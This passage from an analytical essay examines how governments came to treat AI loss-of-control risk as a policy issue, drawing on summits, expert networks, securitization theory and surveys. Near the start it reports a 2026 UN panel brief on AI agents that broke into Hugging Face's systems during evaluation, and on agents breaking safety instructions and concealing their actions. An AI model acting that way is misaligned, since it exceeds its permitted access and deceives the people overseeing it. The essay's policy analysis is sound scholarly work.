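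The report also drew criticism from people who distrust talk of AI as an independent force. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Policies based on that definition could let companies escape blame. The objection is fair, especially for loss of control, where a careless laboratory could conveniently blame the AI.

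On 21 September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its next publication, a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

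The panel found that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, so even an incident that people stopped is relevant. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as reassurance.

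They also found that stopping the agents did not show that people could reliably control such systems, even now. That finding comes close to the advisory body's first condition for reconsidering an agency. The panel could not recommend one because the Assembly had told it not to be prescriptive. It suggested only that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days later, Bengio spoke to the Security Council.

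The Assembly's next chance to respond is in 2027. The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York that year, and its co-chairs must negotiate with governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. In the session that begins that September, member states will review the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

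## Explanations for the change in 2023

In 2016 the White House judged superintelligence too remote to shape policy. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration that mentioned problems of controlling AI. The argument about loss of control had hardly changed in those seven years, so the shift probably resulted from who made the argument, who was listening and what else was happening. At least six explanations are possible, and each implies a different pattern in when and where the change occurred.

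| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Public experience of ChatGPT | Governments change after November 2022 and talk mostly about harms that users can picture |
| New messengers | Governments change soon after hearing from laboratory heads and leading AI scientists |
| Networks of researchers and advisers | The warning succeeds first where such people work in or near government |
| The wish for status | Middle-sized states offer to lead, and would do so on other subjects too |
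| Rivalry between the United States and China | Governments choose measures that hold a rival back |
| Fit with an existing office or treaty | Each office takes up the part of the warning that resembles its usual work |

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 cannot fully explain the change, because British ministers had written fourteen months earlier that they took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's study in November 2022, so its officials had almost certainly begun planning it before the release.

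ChatGPT led journalists to write more about the dangers of AI, but mostly about dangers other than existential risk. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators read 400 randomly chosen sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 per cent. The increase seemed to come from coverage of particular abuses such as fraud. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, shows a sharp rise in coverage from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term ones, and most articles made no argument about risk.

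Diplomats followed the same pattern at the Security Council in July 2023, where far more of them raised false information than loss of control.

ChatGPT may have mattered mainly because it made leaders find time for AI. From late 2019 through 2020, before its release, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). Some were officials in the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and others worked for companies and campaign groups. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. In early 2023 AI became an immediate concern, and people who had been warning about it for years could get meetings.

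### The weeks around the May statement

The best-known people warning officials in 2014 and 2015 were a philosopher and several physicists. By May 2023 they included the heads of the companies that built the most capable systems, along with Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The dates suggest that meeting the executives mattered more to Britain than the statement they signed. Sunak discussed existential threats with Hassabis, Amodei and Altman six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, and he announced his summit eight days after it. The statement therefore cannot have introduced the idea of existential risk to Downing Street, and eight days is a short time to conceive a summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers that June as "in a state of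 panic" and links this to the statement. The statement may have strengthened a decision that was already forming, since the three men who had warned Sunak in person also signed it.

The one-sentence warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" had its clearest effect on the words leaders used. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Leaders could read out one sentence far more easily than they could summarise Bostrom's book. Because the sentence did not explain how extinction might happen, they could also repeat it without accepting any claim about loss of control.

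The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March asked for a six-month pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. Britain's white paper followed a week later and proposed no new regulator, and the taskforce of April was meant mainly to build and spread AI. Officials had probably finished the white paper before the letter appeared, but the taskforce's purpose suggests that a month of warnings from eminent scientists had changed little. The government's tone changed in the week the executives visited.

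One reason may be that a company's warning about its own product sounds like an admission. Critics saw the warnings as a sales pitch, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The companies also offered access to the models, which philosophers could not.

Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio had signed the mild open letter of 2015, so they were not entirely new messengers. But by 2023 they were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction".

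### Experts as a community

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who shape policy when officials are uncertain. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete goals, formed links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and changed how both governments thought about nuclear deterrence, which prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, missed a chance to influence policy together after a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 left the public with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas warned that officials who see experts quarrelling may start to treat them as interest groups.

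In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield takes from the political scientist Cross five conditions under which such a community is influential:

- The issue is uncertain and much discussed.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The policy field is coherent.
- The experts get involved early, or while officials still regard the questions as technical.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors.

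Belfield thought in 2020 that these conditions applied to AI researchers in general. They applied less well to the smaller group that warned about loss of control. Few people outside this group discussed the issue until 2023, and AI researchers never united behind its conclusion, which LeCun and many others rejected. But its members had years of work ready when governments suddenly wanted advice and hardly any official had a settled position. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees, who had worked at a high level in the UN, said that people can rarely make a difference once political positions "have already crystallised". The theory explains why early preparation helped the group in 2023. It also helps to explain why the group lost influence in 2025, when AI had become an ordinary political dispute and disagreement among researchers mattered more.

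### Money and advisers

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, announced a talk on the work and described the community's members as spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, draws on the same study. It mentions a fairly small group's outsized influence on policy, and the danger that people who rely on each other's reputations will all make the same mistakes.

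The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examines who funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in American government offices. Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by a Facebook co-founder and close to effective altruism. The same movement is behind the charity that helped run Finland's study. According to the newspaper, effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree that the United States should restrict chip exports to China.

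Horizon's supporters describe the same placements as a public service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed it stayed in policy or public service. Critics could take that figure as proof of lasting influence, while supporters could take it as proof that the fellows were serious about government work. Neither interpretation shows that a fellow changed a particular decision about loss of control.

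An interviewee who worked to influence legislators told Nathan and Hyams that he had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. He then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which meant the government would spend a significant sum on research into the ethics of the subject. The member, he said, did not really care about or understand these issues. The story is anonymous and comes from the person who takes the credit, but it shows how a single adviser can matter when nobody else involved has a view.

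The network explanation fits Britain best, because institutes in Oxford and Cambridge had been advising officials there since 2014. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passed advice from prominent existential risk scholars to the government, and that Boris Johnson cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord while he was prime minister. Ord had co-written the chapter for the chief scientific adviser in 2014.

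In other places, access to experts was not enough. Bostrom's former colleague Jason Matheny sat on the American commission whose 2021 report had no chapter on loss of control, and Finland's foreign ministry never acted on the warning it had paid for. Mozambique, which had no comparable network, made the boldest offer at the Security Council.

### Status and rivalry

Several observers thought Britain wanted the prestige of leading on AI. In *The AI Safety Summit and Security*, the security analyst Patrick Hinton (2023) reported the view that the summit was an attempt to present Britain as a technology hub. Sunak's claim that Britain could be "the geographical home" of AI safety regulation supports this reading.

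But a wish for status better explains why Britain hosted a summit than why the summit was about safety. The summit Johnson proposed in 2019 was to cover all kinds of emerging technology, and France dropped "safety" from the name when it hosted in 2025. Britain could also have gained prestige from a summit on AI in medicine. It chose safety because its officials already had experts, and a sentence about AGI, to build on.

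Rivalry between Washington and Beijing is a poor explanation for the change in 2023, because American strategies had treated AI as a contest since 2017. Rivalry should also have made agreement harder, yet both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. It does help explain what happened next. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that competition between states makes audiences more willing to accept claims that a technology threatens security, and that limits on visas for Chinese researchers are one result.

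Fear of losing control of AI can arise from ordinary national interest. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests that states all want to keep their monopoly on the use of force, which AI systems that are difficult to control would threaten. The paper also points out that an American rule forcing companies to guard their models against Chinese theft would keep them from terrorists too. The United States ended its biological weapons programme to slow the spread of such weapons to its adversaries, which made the world safer. Rivals can therefore reduce a common danger for selfish reasons, although a race can just as easily make them careless.

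### A task for an office

Officials tend to take up the parts of a warning that resemble work they already do. The State Department bureau that commissioned Gladstone's study normally tries to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. In China, the arms control department deals with AI. In 2024, US Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework for extreme AI risks. The passage that Wasil and Durgin quote from them is about AI that helps people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. There are treaties and offices for most of those dangers, but in 2023 there were none for AI systems that resist their makers.

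The European Union was a partial exception. Its draft law on AI already touched on loss of control, according to Fortune (2023), so European officials probably found the phrase easier to support at Bletchley.

One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees had tried before 2020 to alert decision-makers to the dangers of AGI. This person said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, that officials would consider it "too far out", and that "tail end risk mitigation" might work better because it sounded like something they already did. Another interviewee hoped that within three to five years a four-star general would hear the phrase "existential risk" without taking the speaker for "a doomsday prepper". This happened after about three years.

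Fit explains little about the timing, except that the request to governments had changed. In 2016 researchers mainly wanted money for technical work, a request that was dropped in the last round of the Finnish study. By 2023 they and the companies were asking governments to test models. A government can hire testers and open an institute within months, as Britain did between June and November. The taskforce that became the institute already existed and had £100 million to spend. Testing suited misuse and loss of control equally well, so ministers did not have to choose between them.

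### Did governments accept the claim of a threat?

According to securitization theory, the change depended on whether audiences accepted both the danger and the exceptional measures that go with it. *High vs. Low AGI* lists the public and the legislature among these audiences.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared. They distinguished between texts that present a threat from an enemy and texts that present a risk to be managed with precautions.

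Official texts differed widely. In Biden's executive order, "regulation" accounted for about 20 per cent of the coded passages and "militarization" for under 2 per cent. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report, which mentioned China 696 times, the figures were about 3 and 11 per cent. Only two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security matter at all, one of them the State Department's 2024 statement on AI. The counts measure officials' choice of words, but they don't show how anyone reacted. The two researchers also selected the texts themselves.

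They classified the Center for AI Safety's sentence as the strongest type of claim, because it presented a threat to all of humanity and compared AI with nuclear war. Governments repeated the word "extinction" and agreed to reports, tests and meetings, but nobody in power proposed measures like those justified by the threat of nuclear war. Gladstone's team asked for criminal penalties for training very large models, but Congress did not enact them. By the theory's standard, the claim that AI threatens humanity failed in 2023, or succeeded only in a milder form, as a risk for officials to manage. The claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States was much more successful, and the US government used it to justify export controls that cost American companies sales.

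### Does alarm drive policy?

Roussel and colleagues make the boldest claim for the experts. Their paper uses game theory to ask when two rival states would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too once it believes that

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × L − 1

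Here C is the cost of losing control, W is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), s is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), and L is the state's chance of losing if both behave alike. B is the speed gained by racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with that uncertainty set at 0.1, pausing together makes sense if C is at least about 1.6. If the rival keeps racing, pausing makes sense only once C reaches about 8.9. Between the two figures, each state wants to pause only if it can trust the other to do the same, which is a problem diplomats are trained to handle.

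The equations show why a growing fear of losing control could change a government's choice, but the fear is an input to them. As evidence that it is growing, Roussel and colleagues cite the open letter and the statement on extinction, followed by Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes. They conclude that the warnings "triggered rapid political action" and that the perceived cost of losing control now drives state policy.

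A sequence of events is weak evidence of a cause, and this one starts too late to include Britain's sentence of 2021 and the American contract of 2022. The events of 2025 are even harder to reconcile with the claim, because expert alarm rose while policy moved the other way. That October, Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe, a much stronger demand than in 2023. In the same year, the United States revoked Biden's order, and both countries removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call.

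Expert warnings were probably one of several causes of the change in 2023. Experts supplied the idea of existential risk from AI and the language to describe it, ChatGPT made leaders pay attention to AI, and AI company executives made the warning hard to dismiss as philosophy. Testing AI models gave officials a practical way to respond. Without the years of expert work, governments would probably still have held AI summits in 2023, but about disinformation and jobs.

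In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the American government, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. The middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level of risk they considered acceptable, 61 per cent thought the risk was at least as high as the acceptable level.

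The respondents were not a random sample of officials, the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the results are not directly comparable with the 16 interviews of 2019 and 2020. Still, the fear is no longer eccentric in that profession, and the respondents had expressed it before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They still ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, with 72 per cent placing it in their top three, and they thought no institution was ready to act on a warning sign of lost control. If officials can hold this fear without their governments preparing for it, persuading them is only part of the task.

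### Who chose the danger

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, object that a small and unusual group has had too much say in what counts as a danger to everyone. They argue that on Bostrom's definition, a peaceful world that stopped developing technology for a billion years would count as an existential catastrophe, much as extinction would. They trace this view to three beliefs: that people should be free to become something more than human, that a larger number of happy lives is always better, and that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

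The field also clusters in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from the very rich. Cremer and Kemp argue that its members are not only scholars, because they seek influence over governments and are getting it. Cremer and Kemp would like a wider range of people to take part, through surveys and deliberative meetings.

The criticism is strong against the definition but weaker against the warning about loss of control. Even someone who doesn't care about future generations has enough reason to avoid an AI system that would kill people alive today. Ordinary people also seem to share the worry. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause humanity's extinction.

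Bareis and colleagues instead question the scholarship on existential risk from AI. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, including some that depend on machines becoming conscious. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this. They limited their review to journals because books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate. Their findings therefore apply less to the arguments that reached governments, most of which came from books, open letters and reports.

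*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticises the power of AI companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, a criticism that applies whether or not the danger is real. During the Cold War, societies settled how much risk they would accept from nuclear systems, and engineers still test defence systems against those limits. No such limit exists for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have proposed their own, relying on talk of an arms race and existential risk. The Seoul commitments of 2024 support this criticism. Governments had accepted the companies' warning, then let each of the sixteen companies choose the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, even though everybody else would bear that risk too.
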